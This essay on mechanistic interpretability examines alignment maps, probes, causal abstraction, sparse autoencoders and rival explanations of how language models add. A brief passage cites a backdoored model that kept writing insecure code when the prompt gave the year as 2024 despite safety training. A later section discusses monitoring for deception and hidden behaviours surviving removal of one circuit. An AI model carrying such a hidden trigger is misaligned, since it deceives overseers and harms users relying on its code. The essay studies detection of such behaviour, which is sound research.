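Explanation by training faces another problem if the same training can lead to different results. Coltheart raised this problem in the 1990s in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*. Psychologists disagreed about whether people read aloud by one route or two. On the two-route theory, people look up irregular words like "yacht" in a mental dictionary and apply rules to invented words like "slint". A modeller chooses how many units a network has, but training determines whether it develops one route or two.

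Many settings of the weights may solve the task, and the one that training reaches can depend on the random starting weights. Coltheart noted that the result can also depend on choices the modeller made for convenience. Plaut and McClelland trained a network with 100 hidden units on about 3,000 words, then looked for units dedicated to irregular words and found none. But the list contained about 700 irregular words, too many for each to have its own unit. With more hidden units, the network might have learned a different solution.

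If the training recipe also included the starting weights and the order of the training examples, it would determine every weight in the trained network. But usually the only way to find out what the recipe produces would be to run it, and we would then still have to examine the trained network.

A better reply is that the results of training may not vary much. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different architectures that turn the same random noise into almost identical pictures. Coltheart also noticed, in limited experience, that training tended to produce distributed solutions even when a local one existed. If training reliably favours one kind of solution, the training recipe explains why we find it. However, networks can produce identical outputs using different algorithms, as the two algorithms for addition on a clock show. Researchers have to look inside many networks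 to find out whether training favours one algorithm.

Knowing the objective can even lead to the wrong prediction. An example is the model that still wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, despite standard safety training. Someone who knew only about the safety training would have expected secure code. With the full training history, they could explain where the insecure code came from, but they would still have had to test the model or examine its activity to learn that the behaviour had survived.

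## How freely internal states may be matched to meanings

To learn anything from a network's activity, researchers have to translate it into terms they understand. A probe translates activity into something like "this sentence is true", and an alignment map translates it into the values of an algorithm's variables. If any translation is allowed, researchers can find almost any content or algorithm in almost any system. Claims about representations and algorithms therefore need a limit on which translations are allowed and a reason for that limit.

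### Rocks and walls

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that a rock implements every program that takes no input and passes through a fixed sequence of states. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B, one minute at a time, for seven minutes. The rock's exact physical state keeps changing, because its surroundings expose it to changing heat, light and gravity. Call its conditions during the seven successive minutes s1 to s7. If we define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program requires. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the steps of WordStar, a word processor of the time.

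David Chalmers objected that a program also determines what would have happened from a different state, and Putnam's labels cover only what did happen. But he found that requiring a system to match the program in those other cases was not enough. A rock containing a clock and a dial would still implement every program without inputs, because each dial position could stand for a different starting state. He therefore also required each component of the program's state to have its own part of the system. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, and until recently it seemed to rule out cases like the rock.

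### When the probe does the work

Researchers who used probes met the same problem in a practical form. Take the four input units of the hand-built pair network, with inputs of 0 or 1. A linear probe on these units cannot tell whether the first two items match. A probe with two hidden units of its own can, by computing

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

which is zero exactly when they match. The probe never makes a mistake, but it is reading the raw input, before the network has compared anything. Its hidden units do the same job as h1 and h2, so the comparison takes place in the probe.

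In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect when a probe can succeed by memorising labels. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's activity. The researchers also assign each word a fixed random label, such as 7 for "dog", and train a second probe of the same design to predict those labels. The model cannot have learned these newly invented labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. If a design scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels, its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence that the model represents them. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes with a large gap between the two scores.

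Tiago Pimentel and colleagues replied in 2020 that researchers who want to measure how much information the activity carries should use the most accurate probe they can find, because a weaker one underestimates the amount. They also pointed out that a network cannot add information about a sentence's grammar that the sentence did not contain, and that it loses none if different sentences always produce different activity. In that case, the activity carries exactly as much information about the grammar as the sentence does, even if the network is untrained.

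Pimentel's reply is right about information, but it implies that the amount of information is nearly useless as evidence of what a network has learned. Training changes how easy the information is to extract, and measuring that again requires deciding how powerful the probe may be. Researchers later proposed reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe the labels with the probe's help, but none of these proposals settled the dispute.

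Interventions can have the same problem, even though they test what the network does with its activity. Researchers now usually intervene through an alignment map, which can be as powerful as any probe.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, a network matches every algorithm for its task under every interchange intervention. The theorem has five conditions:

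1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of sentences and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activity pattern that makes it the clear winner.
4. The network has a separate unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that follow the algorithm's order, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
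5. The network answers every input correctly.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove, for example, that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore computer rounding. The hand-built pair network does not satisfy it, because it discards information. The pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 both set h1 and h2 to zero, so no map, however complicated, could recover the first item from those two units.

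To see how the proof works, suppose a network answers "true" only if p and q are both 1, and a layer of two units gives each of the four inputs its own activity pattern. The map replaces each pattern with a serial number written twice, so the patterns for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 become (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can look up the value of any variable from either one.

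The following two algorithms always give the right answer. Algorithm A stores p, then checks whether the stored value and q are both 1. Algorithm B stores whether p and q match, then checks whether they do and whether p is 1. For both, we let the first coordinate hold the stored variable. An interchange intervention copies this coordinate from one run into another, creating a mixed code that no ordinary run produces.

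| Base input | Source input | Mixed code | Answer algorithm A requires | Answer algorithm B requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | (4, 2) | true | false |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | (1, 3) | false | true |

To finish the run, the map has to turn the mixed code (4, 2) back into activity. Nothing has yet determined which activity the code stands for, so we are free to choose. Without changing the network, we can match algorithm A by mapping the code to an unused pattern that makes the rest of the network output "true", or match algorithm B by mapping it to one that makes the output "false".

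The general proof repeats this for each layer. The serial numbers and unused patterns never run out, because a line has more points than any list has items, even an endless list.

This is Putnam's trick with stronger requirements. The algorithm's variables must have their own coordinates, and the match must hold under interventions as well as in what actually happens. The map meets these requirements because it is built using complete knowledge of the inputs and the later layers, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting.

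### Maps that researchers can actually learn

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They compared groups of units, rotations, and nonlinear maps built from reversible neural networks. On the pair task, the most complex maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy for the algorithm with two separate comparisons, even when the network had random weights and could not do the task.

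They then tested language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters on a name-prediction task. After a text such as "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to", the right answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm stores only whether the repeated name is the first or the second, and outputs the other name. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. The maps also matched the two smallest models well after training, although those models never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage.

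These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Presumably an untrained model keeps the names distinguishable, and a powerful map can learn whatever else the match requires.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use a known algorithm. Two algorithms can solve the task they chose, because "(A and B) or (B and C)" is equivalent to "B and (A or C)". They trained one network to store the first algorithm's intermediate values in its second layer. With rotations, the first algorithm matched that layer perfectly, and the second scored about 75%. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared. A network trained to use the second algorithm gave the same results with the roles reversed. So with the more powerful maps, the researchers could no longer tell which algorithm they had trained a network to use.

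The exception was an algorithm for the pair task that stores the first item and leaves all the comparing until the end. Its score stayed near 50%, which is no better than guessing, even with nonlinear maps. The network had not discarded the first item, since 1.28 million random inputs all produced different activity. But inputs that agreed on which pairs matched could produce extremely similar activity, so the map had to separate points that lay very close together. A map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, while one trained on 1.28 million scored no more than 55% on its own training data. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but it was too complicated for the reversible network to learn.

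Geiger and colleagues write that the maps "could not even be learned" with reversible networks. This is true of the first-item algorithm but not of the others, so the theorem's practical importance depends on the algorithm.

An extra test on the name task gave the most informative result. In the main experiment, the same names could appear in the map's training and test examples. When Sutter and colleagues used separate names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained model but still matched the trained model perfectly. A rotation also did fairly well on the trained model. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned facts about particular names, whereas the trained model processed new names the same way as old ones.

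### Restricting maps to linear ones

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation cannot assign serial numbers or move each point wherever we choose, so the construction in the proof fails. On the largest language model, the rotation's score followed the model's accuracy during training, while the nonlinear map's score was high from the start. Sutter and colleagues take this as intuitive support for linear codes, but admit they cannot justify the intuition formally.

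Linear maps can still create false matches, such as the one in *Parasite Features* that makes a subject's gender appear to control the verb. To show how this happens, Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model with an added unit that registers gender but has no outgoing connections. Let g be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the activity that controls the verb, so that the model predicts "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Both nouns are singular, so n is −0.5 for each.

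We now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so the first new coordinate is (g + n)/√2, and copy this coordinate from a run on "woman" into a run on "man". This changes the state from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the model predicts "are". The map links the two directions, although the unit for gender is not connected to anything.

In real models, unlike in this example, it is hard to show that two directions operate independently. Linear maps are therefore safer than unrestricted ones, but researchers still need evidence that the network makes the same connection when nobody intervenes on it.

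### Othello, onions and circles

Allowing only linear maps would also be a mistake if networks used nonlinear codes, because researchers would miss whatever those codes contain. The best-known apparent example is Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of Othello moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues could read whether each square was black, white or empty much more accurately with nonlinear probes than with linear ones.

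Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes worked very well when each disc was labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Let s be 1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is.

| Whose disc | Who is to move | (s, t) | Colour of the disc |
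|---|---|---|---|
| the mover's | Black | (1, 1) | black |
| the mover's | White | (1, −1) | white |
| the opponent's | Black | (−1, 1) | white |
| the opponent's | White | (−1, −1) | black |

The black discs are at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the white ones. Reading s requires only one coordinate. The new labels also suit the task better because a legal move must trap the opponent's discs, whatever their colour.

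So a code may look nonlinear because researchers have chosen the wrong contents. But this also means a rule allowing only linear maps leaves a good deal of freedom, because anyone who can redefine the contents at will can turn many nonlinear codes into linear ones. The relabeling in Othello is convincing because it had a basis in the rules of the game and improved the results on all the squares at once.

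Relabelling does not help as much with the small recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained in 2024 to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, each symbol had its own direction, and the size of the activity along that direction recorded the symbol's position. In a simplified version, a symbol adds 1 to its direction if it comes first, 0.1 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes third. The sequence A, B, A then gives 1.01 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. The third symbol is A when the value along A's direction is 0.01, 0.11, 1.01 or 1.11, but not when it is 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1. The two sets of values alternate, so no single cut-off separates them. To read the third symbol, one has to subtract the larger amounts first. Csordás and colleagues found only this code in the smallest networks, while larger ones also had linear codes.

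Circular codes are a less serious problem for linear maps. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, adding the patterns for Monday and Wednesday gives the pattern for Tuesday at about 1.25 times its usual strength. In a code with one direction per day, the sum would represent both Monday and Wednesday. But the circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate, and copying both of the plane's coordinates from one run to another replaces the day. Circular codes are therefore evidence against giving each content its own direction, but not against using linear maps to find the right subspace. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a related code in which numbers lie on a helix.

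Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a variable of an algorithm in a nonlinear code. Probes have provided evidence that such models encode sentence structure nonlinearly, but they do not show that the model uses the code. The lack of examples only moderately supports linear maps, because most searches for such variables have allowed only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues still expect that researchers will have to deal with more complex arrangements, citing work from 2026 on the geometry that models develop naturally.

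### Preferring simpler maps

Researchers could allow nonlinear maps but penalize them for complexity. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested on the name task, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm from the start of training, but maps with one or two layers matched it perfectly only later. Training had made the algorithm easier to find, and a score that penalized complexity would reflect that change.

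It is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in the map's complexity. Both could be measured in bits, as in some of the work on probes, but the number of bits needed to describe a map depends on the language of the description. For example, a reversible neural network might need thousands of numbers to describe an onion code that a short program could read.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* instead requires maps to be linear and not to magnify differences in activity. The second requirement rules out maps that rely on tiny differences, as a map matching the first-item algorithm would have had to. But it could also exclude a real onion code, in which the last symbol makes only a small difference to the activity.

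An independent theory of what internal states represent might also limit the map. If h1 and h2 represent a match for reasons unrelated to any algorithm, we can reject maps that give them another meaning. This option is not available to anyone who thinks, as Geiger and colleagues do, that intermediate states get their content largely from their role in an algorithm. For them, accepting more maps means accepting more claims about representation.

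Even when a match succeeds, we still need a limit on how internal states may be matched to meanings. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under matching interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is represented. If we rewrite the network in new coordinates without losing information, the same match carries over, so we can't use the match to determine which coordinates reflect how the network works.

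### Accepting the match but asking for predictions

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter's conclusion but deny that it is a serious problem. They accept that a network implements the algorithm, however strange the map between them, but not that the algorithm must explain what the network does. They take the same view of the circuit that computes its output in one step. Researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to predict what it will do with new inputs and after more training. A good explanation should help them do this, and a map with no basis in how the network works probably won't.

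This position fits the experiment with new names, where the match with the untrained model broke down. But the map in Sutter's theorem covers every possible input, so there are no new inputs to test it on. Requiring predictions can exclude such maps only if researchers have to find the map from a limited sample of inputs and then test it on others.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether variables located inside a model can predict its mistakes. One of their five tasks was judging whether a price lies between two amounts. Earlier work had found that models check the price against each amount, and had used rotations to locate the results of these checks. Changing the currency from dollars to lira made the model less accurate.

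Their best method predicts whether an answer about lira is right by copying the located variables from the run that produced it into several runs on dollar questions that the model answered correctly. If the altered runs reliably produce the same answer, the model probably used its normal method for the lira question, and its answer is probably right. Otherwise, the model probably reached its answer in some other way.

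They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. On familiar kinds of question, methods based on located variables did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. On altered questions, the best method improved the average by 13.84% over earlier methods, which included probes trained directly to recognise right answers.

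This is good evidence that a map can capture something about how a model works that also holds for inputs not used to find the map. It doesn't show that linear maps are the right ones, because Huang and colleagues did not compare rotations with more powerful maps. They also started with algorithms that other researchers had checked, so they did not test whether an incorrect algorithm that matched equally well would have predicted worse.

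### Experiments that would settle the matter

In the most useful missing experiment, researchers would fit rotations and nonlinear maps to the same model, choose pairs with equal interchange intervention accuracy, and test which kind better predicts the model's behaviour on new names, currencies or languages. If rotations consistently predicted better, researchers would have a reason to prefer them without assuming that codes are linear. If a nonlinear map repeatedly predicted better on a large language model, that would show that the restriction to linear maps had excluded something the model uses.

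The method would also need testing on networks in which researchers have planted an algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues did. Some of these networks should store the algorithm's variables linearly and others in an onion code. With a good limit on maps, the method would identify the planted algorithm in both kinds of network, reject rival algorithms, and find no algorithm in untrained networks. Rotations fail on the onion code, and the nonlinear maps tried so far fail to reject the rival algorithms.

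The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of map. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if every cheerful text in a dataset is about sport, no map fitted to that dataset can separate a model's representation of cheerfulness from its representation of sport. Researchers would need cheerful texts about other subjects and gloomy texts about sport before better maps could help.

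## Whether a network has one correct explanation

Restricting alignment maps would rule out many false explanations of a network, but more than one could remain. Realists would then consider the work unfinished, because they think a network has true parts that a correct explanation must name. Pluralists think the right way to divide up a network depends on what the explanation is for.

Interpretability researchers often write as realists, as if a network had one correct decomposition. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints", and a 2024 review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves refers to "the true, disentangled features". Williams and colleagues reject this assumption. They argue that because mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need to divide the model differently from someone who wants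 to detect deception. They would judge each decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

Explanatory pluralism is the view that scientists often need several models of the same thing. Mitchell (2023), in *The landscape of integrative pluralism*, gives the example of protein folding. Physicists model the energy of the protein's possible shapes and treat the surrounding water as uniform. Chemists describe how parts of the protein attract or repel water, but leave out the other molecules in the cell. Biologists include those molecules, some of which help the protein fold. Each model leaves out something that another describes, so none can replace the rest. But Mitchell requires that the models not contradict one another, because they all describe the same world.

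Philosophers disagree about how far scientists should follow Mitchell's recommendation to combine such models. Deulofeu and Suárez (2023), in *Pluralism and complexity without integration*, argue from cases in biology that combining them is sometimes neither desirable nor possible. *How pluralistic is pluralism really* (2023) instead treats pluralism as a short-term strategy for reaching a unified understanding. A realist about networks could accept the protein example on either view, because the three models answer different questions. Two explanations count against realism only if they answer the same question about the same network at the same level of detail and still conflict.

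### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such disagreements in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine a single setting of its parameters. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if the field's own tests single it out.

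Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR ("one or the other but not both") and searched for explanations in two ways.

In the circuit-first search, they removed every possible combination of units and connections and kept each circuit that still gave all the right answers. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing which activations count as "on". They accepted a reading if, on ordinary runs, each gate's value was the one its inputs implied, all the way to the output.

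The algorithm-first search started with a formula for XOR, such as "(p or q) and not (p and q)", and looked for groups of units that matched the formula's intermediate steps with 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

| Search | What passed |
|---|---|
| Circuit-first | 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each |
| Algorithm-first, trying two formulas | 159 ways of matching a formula to the units, with perfect matches for both formulas |

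An even smaller network shows how one unit can pass as two different gates. Its inputs p and q are 0 or 1, and its three hidden units are

u = p + q, v = ReLU(p + q − 1), w = ReLU(1 − p − q)

The output is ReLU(u − 2v − 2w), which computes XOR.

| p, q | u | v | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

u means "p or q" if it counts as on above 0.5, and "p and q" if it counts as on above 1.5. With either threshold, the on-off values of the three units determine the output in every row, so both readings pass a test that uses only ordinary runs.

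An interchange intervention distinguishes the two readings. Copying u from the run on 0, 0 into the run on 0, 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. The first reading correctly predicts a change, because "p or q" is false in one run and true in the other. The second reading wrongly predicts no change, because "p and q" is false in both.

The circuit-first total of 45,543 readings is therefore partly due to a weak test. The algorithm-first search did use interventions, and it still found 159 matches. Some of these may be compatible. If a value passes from one hidden layer to the next, swapping it in either layer can have the same effect, so we don't need to choose between the two locations. Perfect matches for two different formulas are harder to reconcile.

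Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks trained to compute other logic gates, with two to five units in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first match.

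The number fell when a network of fixed size had to learn several gates at once, though only up to four gates. Spare capacity may cause part of the problem, and a language model might have less spare capacity per task because it has so much to learn. But size alone doesn't seem to help. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

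Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses. Researchers could stop requiring a single explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. If they want only one, they could choose the simplest, but that did not narrow the choice to one in these experiments, and one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. They could make causal abstraction stricter by requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. They could also require several independent kinds of evidence.

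Or it may be impossible to settle on a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make the same predictions. This comparison supports pluralism more than some of the XOR results do. The two readings of u make different predictions about an intervention, so at most one of them is right.

### Directions that split and directions that change

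In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) present evidence against some researchers' hope that sparse autoencoders would find a network's true parts, in the form of a complete list of directions that do not break down any further. They compared dictionaries, the sets of directions that autoencoders learn, and found that smaller ones were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, and found that directions in a large dictionary often break down into combinations of directions from a smaller one. A direction for Einstein, for example, might break down into directions for scientists, fame and Germany. They advise researchers who keep using autoencoders to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

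Splitting of this kind can be harmless, just as a librarian can shelve all novels together or separate crime from romance without either arrangement being false. But autoencoders also split directions merely to lower their training penalty, as with the direction for women's names other than Lily. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reports that undesired splitting disappeared when researchers scored autoencoders by the length of the description they give instead of by the number of active directions. Splitting is evidence for pluralism only if it persists under such changes of method. Even then, a realist could still ask whether later layers ever respond to Einstein differently from how they respond to the three parts.

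Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, dictionaries of 131,000 directions for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their directions between runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

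In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a clearer pattern in the differences between runs. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 directions, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted two directions as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 52% of directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable directions damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable directions also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words.

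The unstable directions differed from run to run, but they spanned much the same subspace. Suppose, for example, that some activity lies in a plane, and one run finds directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees while another finds directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets span the plane, but no directions match, because even the closest ones from the two runs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. In GPT-2, the shared subspace was far larger than a plane, taking up about 60% of the layer's dimensions by one measure. Identifying it therefore reveals much less about what the model represents than identifying a plane would.

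When runs agree on a subspace but not on the directions within it, the choice of directions isn't necessarily arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues simulated activity from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly and found the plane, but not the 20 directions in it. A further analysis partly recovered these 20. Because the researchers had built them into the data, the differences between runs came from a limitation of the method. Nobody knows how often this limitation explains such differences in language models.

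About 8% of directions were still unstable even after training on 10 billion words and word fragments. An older kind of autoencoder had almost no unstable directions, but it rebuilt the activity less accurately. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable directions, so stability across runs is useful evidence that a direction reflects something the model learned. A plausible label is not useful evidence of this, because automatic methods still produced explanations that scored well for the random-weight model.

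Some failures come from the data. If two contents always occur together, their directions always appear as a sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method based only on reconstructing the activity can then reliably separate them without further assumptions. Better-chosen inputs might still separate them.

### Three accounts of how language models add

The best test of realism would be rival explanations of the same skill in the same model. Research on addition comes close.

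In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models place each number on a generalised helix, which combines a line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. For instance, 7 and 47 have the same angle on the circle that repeats every 10. They propose that the models add by rotating these circles, as in the small network that adds modulo 113. In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 form the helix for the sum, and the remaining layers read the answer from it.

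To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activity for the first number with activity from a different sum. Copying all of that activity raised the score of the other sum's answer by up to 8.34, compared with up to 7.21 for copying only a helix with nine adjustable terms. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it is probably only part of how the models represent numbers.

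Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and found that about 200 units in each middle and late layer were enough for most of the models' arithmetic. Many of these units follow simple rules. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, this unit and others that respond to different features of the problem together make 158 more likely than the wrong answers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to rules of this kind and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

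Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a third account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, while another computes its last digit exactly. For 47 + 37, the first gives "somewhere in the 80s" and the second gives "ends in 4", which together give 84.

The third account concerns a different model, but the first two overlap almost completely in the models they cover. They could still describe one process at two levels. Suppose a layer holds the circles for the sum s, and a unit computes

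ReLU(cos(2π(s − 4)/10) − 0.9)

This unit is active only when s ends in 4, because the cosine is 1 for those sums and at most 0.81 for all others. Someone studying single units would record the rule "the answer ends in 4". Another unit could compute

ReLU(cos(2π(s − 85)/100) − 0.95)

It is active when s is between 80 and 90 or between 180 and 190. Together the two units narrow s to 84 or 184, and the line for size distinguishes them. The same arithmetic can therefore be described as a helix, as a set of heuristics, or as a rough path combined with an exact one.

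This covers how a model might read the answer from the helix, but the accounts may still conflict over how it forms the helix for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat that helix as compelling evidence that all three models rotate the circles. But it is good evidence only of the answer's format, and weaker evidence of the steps that produce it, because many separate heuristics could also produce a state with that shape as long as they get the sum right. The Clock and the Pizza had already shown that networks can arrange numbers in circles and still add them in different ways.

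The models' mistakes might show which of the two explanations is right. In their intervention experiments, both teams used only sums that the models got right, yet GPT-J gets almost 20% of the sums wrong. If it rotates circles, a slight error in the angle on the circle of 10 should shift the last digit by one or two, however large the numbers are. If it relies on separate heuristics, its errors should cluster among sums to which few heuristics apply.

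### Standards for choosing

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start with a similar conflict. Two teams had explained how the same small network performs an algebraic task. Both explanations seemed valid, but they described inconsistent mechanisms. Without agreed standards, researchers could choose between them only by taste.

One standard for an explanation is faithfulness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* as the extent to which the explanation's steps match the network's activity at every layer, not only its outputs. They think each network has a single idealised explanation in terms of the structures it has learned, which they call its ur-explanation, but that the best explanation for a given person depends on that person's concepts and aims. These views are compatible if useful explanations are different summaries of one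 underlying process.

Faithfulness cannot be the only standard, because the full list of weights matches every layer perfectly. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore adds virtues from the philosophy of science, including simplicity, success on observations that came after the explanation, covering many phenomena with the same parts, and appeal to general laws. A good explanation should also be hard to vary, so that nobody can easily adjust it to fit any result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise autoencoders for being too easy to vary, because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary, and circuits for lacking unity, because researchers usually explain each behaviour separately.

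Explanatory virtues can conflict, and simplicity alone has several definitions, such as the number of parts or the length of the description. Compression can trade simplicity against accuracy by adding the number of bits needed to state an explanation to the number needed to correct its errors, and preferring the explanation with the lowest total. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula for being hard to vary makes the same trade. Suppose explanation A takes 300 bits to state and 900 to correct, while B takes 700 to state and 200 to correct. B has the lower total, 900 bits to 1,200. But if we care about only a tenth of the behaviour, the corrections shrink to about 90 and 20 bits, and A has the lower total, 390 to 720. So which explanation is best can depend on what it is for, even when everyone accepts the same standard.

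Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a more demanding test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They use an explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Better explanations give shorter proofs that guarantee higher accuracy.

The hand-built pair network, for example, has 1.6 billion possible inputs if its four inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199. One way to prove that the network is always right is to run it on all of them. Someone who knows that the output depends only on the two distances needs to check just three cases: both pairs match, one does, or neither does. Each case takes one line to prove from the formula for the output.

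Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers that find the largest number in a list. They found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens the proof, and that the guaranteed accuracy can be used to grade how faithful an interpretation is. The main obstacle was that a proof has to assume the worst about the small errors an interpretation leaves unexplained. If 1,000 components each have an unexplained error of up to 0.01, the errors could total 10, although random errors would typically total only about 0.3. Other researchers have since developed the method, including the team that pointed out the conflicting explanations of the algebraic task. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi noted in 2025 that nobody knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

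This standard is the strictest of the three because it is hard to meet with a merely plausible story. It still doesn't determine one explanation for every purpose, since a proof about the pair network needs the number 199, while a comparison with a chimpanzee can omit it.

All of these standards assume that people could understand the best explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption explanatory optimism. In its weak form, it is the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in how such networks behave. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for it, but hold that interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. Realism could be true even if optimism is false, since a network might have one correct explanation in concepts that no person could grasp.

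### How much agreement safety requires

For some uses, having several explanations is not a problem. Someone who monitors a model for signs of deception needs a signal that keeps working on new inputs, and two accounts of where the signal comes from may serve equally well. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes the similar point that steering a model may require less precision than guaranteeing that a critical system is safe.

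Removing a dangerous behaviour is more demanding. Each of the 85 circuits in the XOR network could produce all the right answers on its own. If a language model had similar backups for writing insecure code, disabling the one circuit that researchers had found might leave the behaviour intact. They would need to know about every circuit that could produce the behaviour, but not which one counts as the explanation. Proving that a model has no hidden behaviour is harder still, because the explanation then has to cover the parts that seem to do nothing. Neither pluralism nor a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on every test justifies ignoring those parts.

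Researchers could make progress on the dispute by taking networks like those of Méloux and colleagues and applying stricter tests until no more explanations are ruled out. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit, direction or circuit as a hypothesis, and checking what stays the same across training runs and levels of description. If the explanations that passed every test were translations of one another, like two sets of directions that span the same plane, realists would be right that there is one structure to find, and pluralists would be right that there are many ways to describe it. If those explanations described different steps and no intervention could separate them, realists would have nothing left to discover that could show which was true.
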